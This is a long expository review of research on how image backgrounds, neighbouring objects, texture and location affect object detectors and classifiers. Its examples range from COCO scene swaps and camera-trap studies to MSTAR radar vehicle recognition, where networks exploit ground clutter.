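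The choice of backgrounds made an even bigger difference. As a check, the researchers sorted scenes by how closely the spelling of their names matched a phrase about the object, which is effectively a random order. Misses still rose by 40 to 126 per cent, so much of the increase comes from swapping the background, however compatible the new one is. But when they sorted scenes by how often object and scene occur together, without NPMI's correction for common objects, the change in misses ranged from −15 to +23 per cent. Three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the original photographs, although all five produced far fewer boxes. The researchers read this as further support for suppression, but it supports only the fall in boxes, not a general rise in misses.

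Cutting and pasting may account for part of the effect. The study has no equivalent of the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9, but two of its other experiments are rough substitutes. Moving an object to another place in its own photograph, which also requires cutting and pasting, raised misses by 16 per cent on average. Replacing the background with a plain colour raised them by 13 per cent, although that removes the natural scene entirely. Both increases are smaller than those from most natural backgrounds, though the sets of images differ. This suggests that an unfamiliar scene causes more misses than a plain background. The researchers also varied the blending from raw pasting to heavy smoothing, which changed the size of the loss but not the shape of the curve.

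Their last check used unaltered COCO photographs. A scene classifier labelled the scene in each one, and the researchers sorted 36,335 objects into fifths by their NPMI with that scene. Detection was again best in the middle fifth. Compared with that fifth, the least compatible fifth had 23 to 35 per cent lower AP and 29 to 66 per cent more misses. The most compatible fifth had 6 to 14 per cent lower AP and 8 to 23 per cent more misses.

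Pasting cannot explain these differences, but object size, crowding and class could. Size and crowding vary with the type of scene. For example, people in a stadium are small and overlap, while a person in a living room is usually large and alone. The fifths may also contain different mixes of easy and hard classes. Isolating the effect of the scene would require comparing objects of the same class and similar size in different places.

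### Training on altered pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained YOLO26M on the 118,000 COCO training images plus about 11,000 altered ones. Each of the five versions got one kind of alteration: new backgrounds, or objects that were shrunk, enlarged, rotated or moved. On unaltered test photographs, all five missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects than the detector retrained on COCO alone. New backgrounds reduced misses by 18 per cent, and shrinking objects reduced them by 21 per cent. In a further run, backgrounds of artificial noise reduced misses by 22 per cent, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on showing objects in a variety of real places.

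The relative figures again look larger than the absolute ones. With new backgrounds in training, misses fell from 0.123 to 0.101 per image, while the number of boxes rose by 36 per cent. Newly found test objects can account for only a minority of the extra boxes, and some of the rest could be false alarms. In this experiment, AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version of the detector, which suggests that each image had one scored object and that AP was effectively the share of objects the detector found. AP therefore reflects the full change in misses here, and the same improvement is a 2.5 per cent rise in hits or an 18 per cent fall in misses.

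Training on new backgrounds only slightly reduced the loss of AP on new backgrounds. The score rose from 0.346 to 0.385, where 1 means no loss. Both scores are far below the 0.93 for YOLO26M in the main test, and it is unclear what in the set-up causes this gap.

### When the background matters less

A detector that counts harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska, was much steadier. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned YOLOv9 on 1,897 such images. They then took 44 test images in which it had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, and pasted the seals from each image into 15 artificial settings. The detector missed the seals in 42 of the 660 new images, or 6.4 per cent.

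The losses were concentrated in beach scenes (14, or 31.8 per cent of the beach pictures), rocky scenes (8) and winter scenes (7). Offices, cities and deserts caused almost none, even though the training data contained no seals in offices, so unfamiliarity does not explain the losses. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the animals' features, which would make the losses mostly an effect of visibility rather than learned associations. In some other settings, such as clouds and photo studios, the detector reported seals that were not there.

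The test was easier than *ContextShift* because it started only from seals that the detector had already found. The training data may also have taught the detector to rely little on the background. If nearly every picture shows ice and water, and most of the ice has no seal on it, then ice is a poor predictor of seals. If a vehicle detector were trained on tanks in one place and trucks in another, the background would predict the type of vehicle, and the detector could learn to rely on it.

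A detector also relies on background more for some classes than for others. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) placed cut-out objects on ten backgrounds and ran three detectors on them. The detectors' confidence in ordinary objects varied noticeably with the background, but it depended less on background for objects with a standard shape and colour, such as stop signs. Military vehicles of one type share a shape, but paint, netting and stowed equipment make them less uniform than stop signs.

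An object's position within a scene can also affect detection. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports tests of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes. The tests used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads, and the detector's misses depended more on an object's location than on its type. Even when the object was always a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the road. A tester who puts the target in the same spot for every run could easily overlook such a region.

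### Objects that usually appear together

Nearby objects can change while the ground stays the same, so a fuel truck beside a tank can affect detection of the tank separately from the sand under the tank.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. Depending on the elephant's position, the detector found it, missed it or labeled it a chair. In some positions, the elephant also made the detector stop detecting other objects in the room, such as a cup and a book, even when it did not touch them.

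The researchers measured these side effects by moving pasted objects across 29 images in small steps. By a fairly loose criterion, the detections of the original objects changed at 20.6 per cent of positions, often because the pasted object covered something. Among positions where it overlapped none of the original detections, 4.5 per cent still showed a change. One possible cause is that features near one object carry information about another. Another is that, in step 4, the loss of one box lets an overlapping box through. The sharp edges of the pasted objects may also have contributed.

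Two years later, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, showed how lopsided such pairings are in training data. In COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. Their measure of bias, which they applied to classifiers, is

bias(b, z) = (mean predicted probability of b in images of b with z) / (mean predicted probability of b in images of b without z)

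If a classifier gives "tank" an average probability of 0.8 when a fuel truck is present and 0.4 when it is not, the bias is 0.8/0.4, or 2. This ratio has the same weakness as the comparison of unaltered photographs above, since skis without a skier may also be harder to recognize because they are lying in a heap or half buried in snow.

Singh and colleagues proposed a training method that reserves part of the network's features for objects that appear without their usual context. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found similar gaps but less benefit from the method in some cases. For the attribute "long-legged" in pictures of animals, the method raised the score without the usual context from 18.5 to 29.1 in the original study, but lowered it from 12.0 to 9.4 in the replication.

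Current detectors still do worse when an object's usual neighbours are missing. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied NPMI to pairs of objects instead of objects and scenes. In COCO, a toaster and a microwave are a typical pair, a toaster and a car are an atypical one, and a toaster and a giraffe never appear together. For each class, the paper compared AP on photographs with only typical neighbours to AP on photographs with only atypical ones, ignoring neighbours in between. With atypical neighbours, AP was 9.5 points lower for one version of the detector Co-DINO, 5.4 lower for a version with a larger first stage, and 6.3 lower for Grounding DINO.

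Real photographs with odd neighbours may be harder in other ways too, so Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled the number of neighbours and how typical they were. They tested a Co-DINO that they had trained with standard image alterations:

| Neighbours in the scene | AP, typical | AP, atypical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the background varies) | 90.8 | 87.9 | 2.9 |
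| Four | 85.5 | 77.3 | 8.2 |

The difference grew with the number of neighbours, as it would if the neighbours caused it. For Grounding DINO, the average difference in these scenes was only 2.4 points, compared with 6.3 on real photographs. Much of its loss on the photographs may therefore come from the size, crowding or visibility of the objects.

People named the main object in 98.3 per cent of artificial scenes without neighbours and in 97.3 per cent of those with neighbours that never appear with it in COCO. A classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 67 per cent on the same scenes. This makes faulty rendering an unlikely explanation for the losses, although the check used an early version of the scenes and did not include a detector.

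Breaking up the usual object pairs in training helped much more on artificial scenes than on real ones. Gairola and colleagues pasted extra objects into the training pictures, favouring those that rarely or never appear with the main object, and added some generated scenes. The version of Co-DINO that did best on artificial scenes scored 8.8 points higher with atypical neighbours than the version with standard training. The version that did best on real photographs gained 1.5 points with atypical neighbours, and the gap between typical and atypical neighbours shrank only from 9.2 to 8.5 points. The extra training scenes came from the same generator as the artificial test scenes, which may have made that test easier.

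### Texture and colour in detectors

Most evidence on texture comes from classifiers, and the Pascal VOC gain from stylised training is only indirect evidence about detectors. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test on 68 models in *Trapped in texture bias?*. Most of the models were for instance segmentation, a form of detection that outputs an object's exact outline as well as its box. They gave COCO objects the textures of random paintings and left the background unchanged so that each object's contour stayed visible.

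At full strength, the models kept on average 47 per cent of their original AP. Some of this loss comes from the program that applies the style, which slightly damages the image even at zero strength. That damage alone reduced AP to 72 per cent of the original, so the further drop of 25 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of the unfamiliar texture. For large objects, AP fell from 87 per cent of the original at zero strength to 56 per cent at full strength.

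Theodoridis and colleagues also restyled only the background, leaving the objects unchanged. Large objects were hardly affected, but AP for small objects fell to 63 per cent of the original. They conclude that models need context to find small objects. However, the figure was also 63 per cent at zero strength, when the background looked almost unchanged. The drop evidently came from the loss of fine detail around small objects, and a new kind of background did not lower AP further.

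Three model families (YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2) were the most robust to new textures, and deeper networks did better than shallow ones. The data and method used to pretrain the first stage had little effect, which fits the earlier finding that a classifier's shape bias may not carry over to a detector built on it.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a smaller experiment on colour in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*. They trained detectors on street pictures of buses and trucks in which they controlled how strongly colour predicted the class. As the share of white trucks rose from 75 to 90 per cent, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 per cent in test pictures with the same bias, but truck mAP fell by 21 per cent on the original, unbiased test pictures.

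A developer who tested only on pictures like the training set would have seen an improvement. Every picture still showed the truck's shape, and at the lowest setting a quarter of the trucks were not white, yet a moderate change in the colour mix caused the drop. Because the researchers selected real photographs and did not repaint the vehicles, white trucks may also have differed from the others in model or use. An army's vehicles may differ in the same way if it paints them by unit or theatre.

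These experiments measure reliance on texture, not preference for it, because a random painting is not the texture of any other class. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues came a little closer to measuring preference in the seal study, where they replaced seals with generated boats. The detector reported 10 of the 20 convincing boats as seals. It usually detected nothing when the same places contained only ice, so the surroundings were probably not enough to cause the error. The researchers attribute the error to edges and textures that boats and seals share, but the test cannot separate the effect of edges from that of textures.

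A true cue-conflict test would put a truck's paint pattern on a tank and record whether the detector reports a tank, a truck or nothing. Few published studies have run such a test on detectors. The shape-bias scores used for classifiers have no established counterpart for detectors, and they leave out cases where conflicting cues make a detector report nothing.

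## Camera traps: the same animals at new locations

Most of the experiments described so far used edited pictures, and the editing may have caused some of the errors. Camera traps allow a comparison without editing. A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in the wild, where heat or motion triggers it. Each camera stays in one place, so all its pictures show the same ground, rocks and bushes, which differ from those at other cameras. Cameras in one region photograph mostly the same species, and no photographer chooses the angle or waits for good light. Researchers can therefore train a network on pictures from some cameras and test it on pictures from others, and the main difference is the location.

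### Twenty sites in the American Southwest

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses 57,868 pictures from 20 camera locations picked at random from the American Southwest. The pictures cover 15 classes of animal, such as coyote and bobcat, and some are empty. The training images came from ten "seen" locations, which the researchers call cis-locations. They used nine "unseen" locations only for testing, and the last one to help decide when to stop training.

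To get test images from the locations seen in training, the researchers trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. Alternating the days kept season and vegetation nearly the same in both sets. When they split the pictures at a single date instead, changes in the plants and in the mix of species made the test harder even at the same locations.

The researchers trained one classifier on full images and another on images cropped to the hand-drawn box around each animal. They also trained Faster R-CNN to detect the animals. The cameras take a burst of up to five frames per trigger, about a second apart. In the table's sequence rows, each burst is scored by its most confident prediction.

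| Task and measure | Seen locations | Unseen locations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the species, full image: error (%) | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Naming the species, crop: error (%) | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Naming the species, crop, whole sequence: error (%) | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Detection, single frame: mAP | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Detection, whole sequence: mAP | 84.8 | 84.1 |

The models misidentified species more than twice as often at unseen locations as at training locations. More training images from the same locations hardly helped. The crop classifier's accuracy at unseen locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expect that far more than ten would narrow the gap between seen and unseen locations.

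### The effect of cropping

Cropping removes most of the background, so it should show how much of the gap in error between seen and unseen locations the background causes. The answer depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Cropping reduces the difference from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but the ratio of error at unseen locations to error at seen ones rises slightly, from 2.2 for full images to 2.4 for crops.

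The calculations rest on different assumptions about what cropping does. If cropping only removes misleading background, then the background outside the box caused the 10.6 points of the gap that disappeared, and the other half has some other cause. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps at both seen and unseen locations. The classifier resizes every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant fox that is small in the full image fills most of a crop. At seen locations, where the background was familiar, cropping cut the error by 57 per cent. The same proportional cut at unseen locations would reduce the error from 41.0 to 17.5 per cent, close to the actual 19.6. Enlargement alone could therefore explain all of the narrowing.

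So the background outside the box may account for anywhere from almost none to half of the gap. Cropping to the box also leaves in some background, such as the ground between an animal's legs and the grass in front of its body.

In other data, cropping nearly closed the gap. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviews 201 studies of automated camera-trap analysis, including a survey across forests and other habitats with different degrees of disturbance. The survey's classifier was scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. With whole images, its F1 was 0.47 overall but 0.27 in habitats with a degree of disturbance missing from training. With crops, its F1 was 0.77 overall and 0.73 in those habitats. The share of the loss due to background evidently differs a good deal between datasets.

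### Finding an animal and naming it

Detection suffered much less than classification in the Southwest. Detection error, measured as 100 minus mAP, rose by 30 per cent at unseen locations, but by less than 5 per cent with sequences. An animal usually moves during a burst, so one frame may show it clearly even if it is blurred or partly hidden in the others. A parked vehicle in front of a fixed camera would look nearly the same in every frame, so extra frames might help less.

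Even with sequences, the classifier's error more than doubled. In one burst, it labeled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, with a mean confidence of 0.82. Finding an animal may simply be easier than naming it, since Beery and colleagues say the scoring rule for sequences requires a well-placed box and don't mention the species.

The detector was also less reliable than you might expect from its mAP. At the threshold needed to find 95 per cent of the animals, its precision was about 1 per cent, or roughly 99 false boxes for every correct one.

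### Were the unseen locations harder anyway?

There were only nine unseen locations, so they could have been harder than the seen ones by chance, whatever a network had trained on. This can be checked with results from *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026), which tests several CLIP-type networks on crops from the same two groups of locations. In one experiment, the networks had trained on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of camera-trap pictures from Tanzania, so both American groups were new to them. In another, they had trained on images from the ten seen locations, as in the original study. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

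| Network | Trained in Tanzania: ten sites | Trained in Tanzania: nine sites | Trained at the ten sites: ten sites | Trained at the ten sites: nine sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildCLIP | 41.6 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 84.5 |
| CLIP Adapter | 27.5 | 16.2 | 79.5 | 69.1 |
| BioCLIP Adapter | 14.2 | 8.6 | 77.1 | 63.5 |

All three networks did better on the ten sites even when they had trained at neither group of sites. For the CLIP Adapter, the difference was about as large (11 points) as after training at the ten sites (10 points). For the other two, it was roughly half as large. A point of accuracy doesn't mean the same at 20 per cent as at 80, so one column can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, part of the gap that Beery and colleagues measured probably arose because the pictures from the nine sites were harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

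The table also shows progress since 2018 at unseen locations. WildCLIP's error there was 15.5 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for the original crop classifier. Its error at seen locations, 8.3 per cent, was close to the original classifier's.

### What changes along with the scenery

A new location changes more than the background. *Is conservation AI ready?* lists vegetation, infrared lighting, camera placement, occlusion, posture and the regional mix of species, all of which can change while the species in the picture stays the same. Cameras differed even among the 20 sites in the Southwest, where some used infrared light at night and others used a white flash.

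The effect of the species mix is especially hard to separate from that of the scenery. Beery and colleagues found that the seen and unseen locations had similar species overall, and concluded that the mix probably doesn't explain the gap. But each location had its own mix. If one camera photographs mostly rabbits, the bushes in front of it predict "rabbit", as sand can predict "tank". A network that relies on those bushes loses this cue at a new camera.

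Viewing distance and angle can affect accuracy more than the scenery does. Alsini's review includes a system that identifies bats at their hibernation sites. It was 99.3 per cent accurate at the sites it had trained on. At new sites, it was 96.7 to 98.2 per cent accurate when the camera was less than 3 metres away and at an angle of less than 45 degrees, as in training. With other camera placements, accuracy ranged from 17.8 to 90.8 per cent.

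The review also describes two classifiers that labelled videos of deer and pigs on the tropical island of Guam. One, trained on similar-looking animals in temperate surroundings, was 78 to 84 per cent accurate. The other, trained on African animals in tropical surroundings, was 39 to 67 per cent accurate. The resemblance of the animals seems to have mattered more here than that of the background, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways too.

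### Pasting animals onto new backgrounds

Controlled background swaps can isolate the effect of scenery, and researchers have tried them as a training method on camera-trap images. In *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025) used Snapshot Serengeti and randomly assigned 80 per cent of its locations to training and 20 per cent to testing. They repeated the experiment ten times with new random splits, so that the result would not depend on one group of unusually hard test locations.

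Mesnage and colleagues used a segmentation program to cut animals out of camera-trap pictures, discarded the bad cut-outs, and pasted the remaining 3,585 onto pictures without animals. They trained one small YOLOv5 detector on 500 real images per species, and another on the same images plus 500 pasted ones per species. At unseen locations, the pasted images raised mAP by 0.0156 on average. The researchers describe this as a gain of 8 per cent, which implies a starting mAP of only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection improved for most species but became substantially worse for eight, including elephants and hippopotamuses.

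The gain is small given that the empty pictures came from the test locations, so the detector had already trained on the backgrounds used in the test. If unfamiliar scenery were the main obstacle, this would probably have helped more, unless the pasted animals looked too artificial to teach the detector much. Part of the gain could also come from doubling the number of training images. Pasting the same animals onto backgrounds from the training locations would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include this control.

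A developer with empty pictures of the place where a detector will operate could use the same method. The detector's score at that place would then be a poor predictor of its score anywhere else.

### Six points to seventy

Losses at new locations have been well known since 2018, but many studies still don't measure them. In Alsini's review of journal articles from 2020 to 2026, 62 per cent of the studies tested a system beyond its training data, for example at new sites, on another dataset or in a later period. Another 30 per cent tested only on a random split of the same data, and the rest reported neither kind of test. The share of studies that test beyond the training data has not risen since 2020.

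Splitting images at random into training and test sets can make a detector look much more accurate than it is, because nearly identical frames from one burst may end up in both sets. One insect detector in the review had an mAP of 96.1 on its original test set but 25.8 on images from a new field study that excluded such duplicates. Different insects, and plants that grew into view, also contributed to the drop.

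Alsini puts the measured losses at between six and nearly seventy points. That range covers very different experiments, scored in different ways, so it doesn't describe what a typical system loses. The largest loss is from the CLIP Adapter in the table above, which scored 84.8 per cent on pictures from Tanzania and 16.2 per cent at the nine American sites. The continent, the cameras and the list of species changed along with the scenery. Santamaria and colleagues found that CLIP without the African training scored 34.7 per cent at the same nine sites. Training on African animals had made the network worse at American ones, and much of the loss has nothing to do with backgrounds.

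One of the smaller drops was from an F1 of 0.964 to 0.909 in new areas, for a classifier pretrained on worldwide data and fine-tuned on 15 Australian species.

A study in Canadian parks comes closer to testing location alone. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) trained six networks on 47,279 images from 36 locations. Accuracy on full images fell from 95.6 per cent at the training locations to 68.7 per cent at unseen ones. This 27-point loss is slightly larger than the 22-point loss in the Southwest.

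Other pairs of figures are not comparable. In *The successes and pitfalls*, a study from the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone, a detector got 81.3 per cent of single images right at its training cameras and 50.9 per cent of events right at twelve others. An event is a whole visit by an animal or group, and it counted as right only if the detector got both the species and the number of animals correct. Most of the twelve cameras stood in similar woodland clearings, so the stricter measure may explain much of the difference.

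### Variation between sites and within one site

An average over new sites hides how much the sites differ. Jeon, Tian and colleagues introduced the StreamTrap benchmark in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). It covers 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 pictures over at least six months. They first tested BioCLIP 2, a network trained on images and names of organisms, without fine-tuning. It classified cropped pictures of animals, choosing only among the species known to occur at each camera.

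The network's accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90 per cent at 161 cameras but between 50 and 80 per cent at 162 others. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in the cameras' species lists, since choosing among three animals is easier than choosing among fifteen. The network's average confidence was moderately correlated with its accuracy, but many cameras did not fit the pattern, so a user who wants to know how well the network works at a new site has to label some pictures from that site.

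Earlier benchmarks treated each site as a single fixed condition. The iWildCam competitions divide their pictures by camera, so that every test camera is new. A version of iWildCam is also part of WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for data that differ from the training data. Jeon and colleagues followed each camera through successive periods of about 30 days. Over a year, plants grow, the light changes and different animals pass by. Alsini's review describes a network trained in 2017 at watering places in Texas, which recognised 96 per cent of pictures without animals as empty, but only 78 per cent at the same sites in 2019.

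Jeon and colleagues measure one part of this drift with

shift = average over successive periods of Σ_c |p_c(now) − p_c(next)|

where p_c is the share of a camera's pictures that show species c. If 70 per cent of the pictures show deer and 30 per cent foxes in one month, and the next month is half and half, the shift is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Two cameras in the study had average shifts of 0.12 and 0.77. The formula contains only the species, so it can't show how much the scenery drifted. The researchers illustrate that with photographs from one camera, in which vegetation, light and weather all change.

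Fine-tuning a network on a camera's earlier pictures can make it less accurate on later ones. At 20 of the cameras, BioCLIP 2 had an average accuracy of 75.8 per cent without fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on all earlier pictures from the same camera, its accuracy in the next period was only 53.2 per cent. A method that changes few of the network's parameters and compensates for rare species raised accuracy to 82.2 per cent. The same method reached 90.4 per cent when the training pictures came from every period, including later ones. That gain of about 8 points includes the effects of both drift and additional training data.

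Ordinary fine-tuning made the network worse at 214 of the 546 cameras even with training pictures from every period, so drift is not the only difficulty. At an average camera, two species account for about 71 per cent of the pictures, which leaves few examples of the others.

### Models that transfer well

Some models lose little performance at new sites. The best known of these is MegaDetector, a Faster R-CNN detector trained on camera-trap pictures from many parts of the world. It detects animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species, and about a quarter of the studies in Alsini's review use it. Its accuracy was 96.0 per cent for animals and 99.3 per cent for vehicles across 159 cameras in three regions of Bavaria, with no local training.

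A narrowly trained detector can do much worse than MegaDetector at a new location. The review includes a YOLOv5 system that was 96 per cent accurate in the forest where it was trained. On semi-arid heathland, with the same type of camera, its accuracy was 47 per cent, no better than chance. MegaDetector had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98 at the same heathland sites.

MegaDetector also fails, often on small or distant animals. In the Arctic, it labelled about 95 per cent of motion-triggered pictures correctly but only 56 to 62 per cent of pictures taken at fixed intervals, in which animals were often far away. The smallest animal it found was 60 pixels, whereas people found animals of 4 pixels. In pictures of lake birds, it missed nearly half of the birds even at a confidence threshold of 0.1, and more than 97 per cent of its detections were wrong. It can also perform badly at some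 sites even when its average accuracy is good. In one of the Bavarian regions, its accuracy for people ranged from 52 to 98 per cent between sites.

Its task is also easier than naming species. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained two classifiers on 3 million images from 18 American studies. The first decided only whether a picture contained an animal, and its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on held-out pictures from the same studies and 91 to 94 per cent on pictures from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. The second named the species, and its accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent to between 36 and 91 per cent on four other North American datasets.

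Species classifiers with broad training can do better than that. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) used photographs from British volunteers to test three versions of DeepFaune, a classifier built with pictures from more than 50 French organisations. All three were about 90 per cent accurate on 1,850 images from contributors whose pictures were not in the training archive. Fergus reports no matching score for familiar sites, so the loss in accuracy at new sites is unknown, but it can't have been more than about 10 points.

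Variety in the training pictures seems to matter more than their number. In *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images*, Shepley, Falzon and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for hyenas, rhinoceroses and pigs on photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist, which show animals in many settings and at many distances. On Snapshot Serengeti, these detectors had an mAP of 82 to 89, compared with 39 to 67 for detectors trained on camera-trap pictures from other places. For hyenas and pigs, the training sets were of similar size, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. Picture quality might explain it, because several of the camera-trap sets contained many dark, infrared or partly hidden animals.

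Tabak and colleagues also found that accuracy on outside data rose as they added training datasets. In the Southwest, however, training on ten locations was hardly better than training on two. Those ten were all in one region, while the datasets Tabak and colleagues added came from different states and studies. Adding sites may therefore help mainly when they differ from those already in the training set.

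## Military target images: when the background gives away the class

Military vehicle images are scarcer than wildlife photographs. The best-known public set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images from the 1990s that Sandia National Laboratory collected for the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neural networks now classify about 99 per cent of its vehicles correctly, but they can classify most of them even when the vehicle is missing from the image.

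### What a radar image shows

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes it receives along the flight path, as if one very long antenna had received them. Each pixel records the strength of an echo. A vehicle's metal edges and corners appear as bright points, but the colours of its paint don't appear. The vehicle also blocks the pulses from reaching the area behind it, which leaves a dark shadow in the image. The rest of the image is clutter, the echoes from the ground and whatever else stands on it.

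Clutter is therefore the background of a radar image. The shadow also lies outside the vehicle, but its outline depends on the vehicle's shape and height, so it is a more legitimate cue. Texture in a radar image is the spatial pattern of stronger and weaker echoes. Some of it is speckle, a grain that arises because the echoes of many small reflectors within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, note that the height, sparseness and water content of vegetation also affect the clutter, even on flat grassland. (ATR is automatic target recognition.)

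### Ten vehicles on grass

The usual MSTAR benchmark has ten classes, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle in the centre. The radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, a difference that hardly changes the view of the ground.

The vehicle types in MSTAR seem to have stood on different ground. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that images of one type often share the same background. The differences between backgrounds must be subtle, because MSTAR covers only three grassland sites and most of the public images come from one of them (Liu, Li and colleagues, *ATRNet-STAR*, 2025). Perhaps each vehicle stood on its own patch of a field, but the collection details that could settle this are not public.

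Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) with showing that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that was the same in the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it was more than 40 per cent accurate, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

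### Hiding the vehicle

Two later experiments used similar masks to measure different things. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole images and blacked out parts of the images only during testing, which shows which parts that network relies on. Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of mask and tested it with the same mask, which shows how much information each part of the image contains.

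| Visible part of the MSTAR image | Masked in the test only: accuracy (%) | Masked in training and test: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 99.1 |
| Vehicle | 34 | 98.5 |
| Clutter | 23 | 73.3 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33 | – |
| Clutter and shadow | 27 | – |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65 | – |

Shaya measured the 73.3 per cent accuracy after blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A smaller mask of 64 by 64 pixels gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 per cent, so most of the information doesn't come from the area right beside the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch still reached 39.9 per cent with a frame only 8 pixels wide.

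The "vehicle" row shows that the two columns measure different things. The vehicle alone is enough for a network trained on vehicles against black, but the network trained on whole images fell to 34 per cent. That fall comes partly from reliance on clutter and partly from the unfamiliar black area. Even hiding the shadow, which is already dark, lowered the score by 33 points.

Reliance on the background also varied between vehicle types within the same network. Belloni and colleagues' network recognised the ZSU, an air-defence vehicle, 99 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone and 4 per cent from the clutter alone. It recognised the BTR-70 personnel carrier 6 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone and 70 per cent from the clutter alone. The ZIL truck scored 97 per cent from clutter alone, but the researchers suspect that the network may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain.

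Accuracy also falls when the test images have different clutter. In work by Geng and colleagues that Shaya cites, it fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

### Dividing the credit

Because the parts of an image interact, the loss from hiding one part depends on which others are visible. Li and colleagues handled this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. With clutter C, target T and shadow S as the players, the contribution of clutter is

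φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

where v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed parts are visible, and ∅ means that none are. Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to some combination of the other parts.

Belloni and colleagues' accuracies can serve as a worked example, assuming 10 per cent accuracy for an entirely black image. The four terms for clutter are 13/3, 31/6, 11/6 and 65/3, which add up to 33 points. Clutter, vehicle and shadow together account for 88 points (98 minus 10), so clutter's share is about 38 per cent. The vehicle's share is 47 per cent and the shadow's is 15 per cent.

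Li and colleagues used the networks' internal scores instead of accuracies and found clutter shares between 27 and 50 per cent in eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest share and the highest test accuracy (98.2 per cent). These shares come from showing masked images to networks trained on whole images, so they have the same weakness as the first column of the table.

The researchers then looked for the property of the clutter that identifies the class. They measured the signal-to-clutter ratio,

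SCR = 20 · log₁₀(mean brightness of target / mean brightness of clutter)

so a vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has an SCR of about 12 decibels. The ratio differed between classes, but each class had similar values in training and test. When the researchers rescaled the clutter so that every image had an SCR between 11 and 14, the networks relied on clutter less. The larger networks still relied on it noticeably, and since rescaling leaves the pattern of the clutter intact, Li and colleagues conclude that these networks had learned its texture too.

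Shaya's result supports the same conclusion. Preparing the images stretched the contrast of the visible pixels to a common range, which removes most differences in overall brightness, but the class could still be identified from clutter in nearly three quarters of the images.

### A dispute over heatmaps

By contrast, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) state that their network classified MSTAR images only by the target, not the clutter. They used three methods for estimating which parts of an image matter to a network, including Grad-CAM, which displays the result as a heatmap. But Heiligers and Huizing (2018) had also used Grad-CAM and, according to Shaya, found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

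The networks may really differ this much. The heatmaps are also weaker evidence than masking. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues warn in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* that the areas a heatmap highlights are not always the ones that influence the network's answer. Even a reliable heatmap of one network could not overturn Shaya's finding that the clutter contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles.

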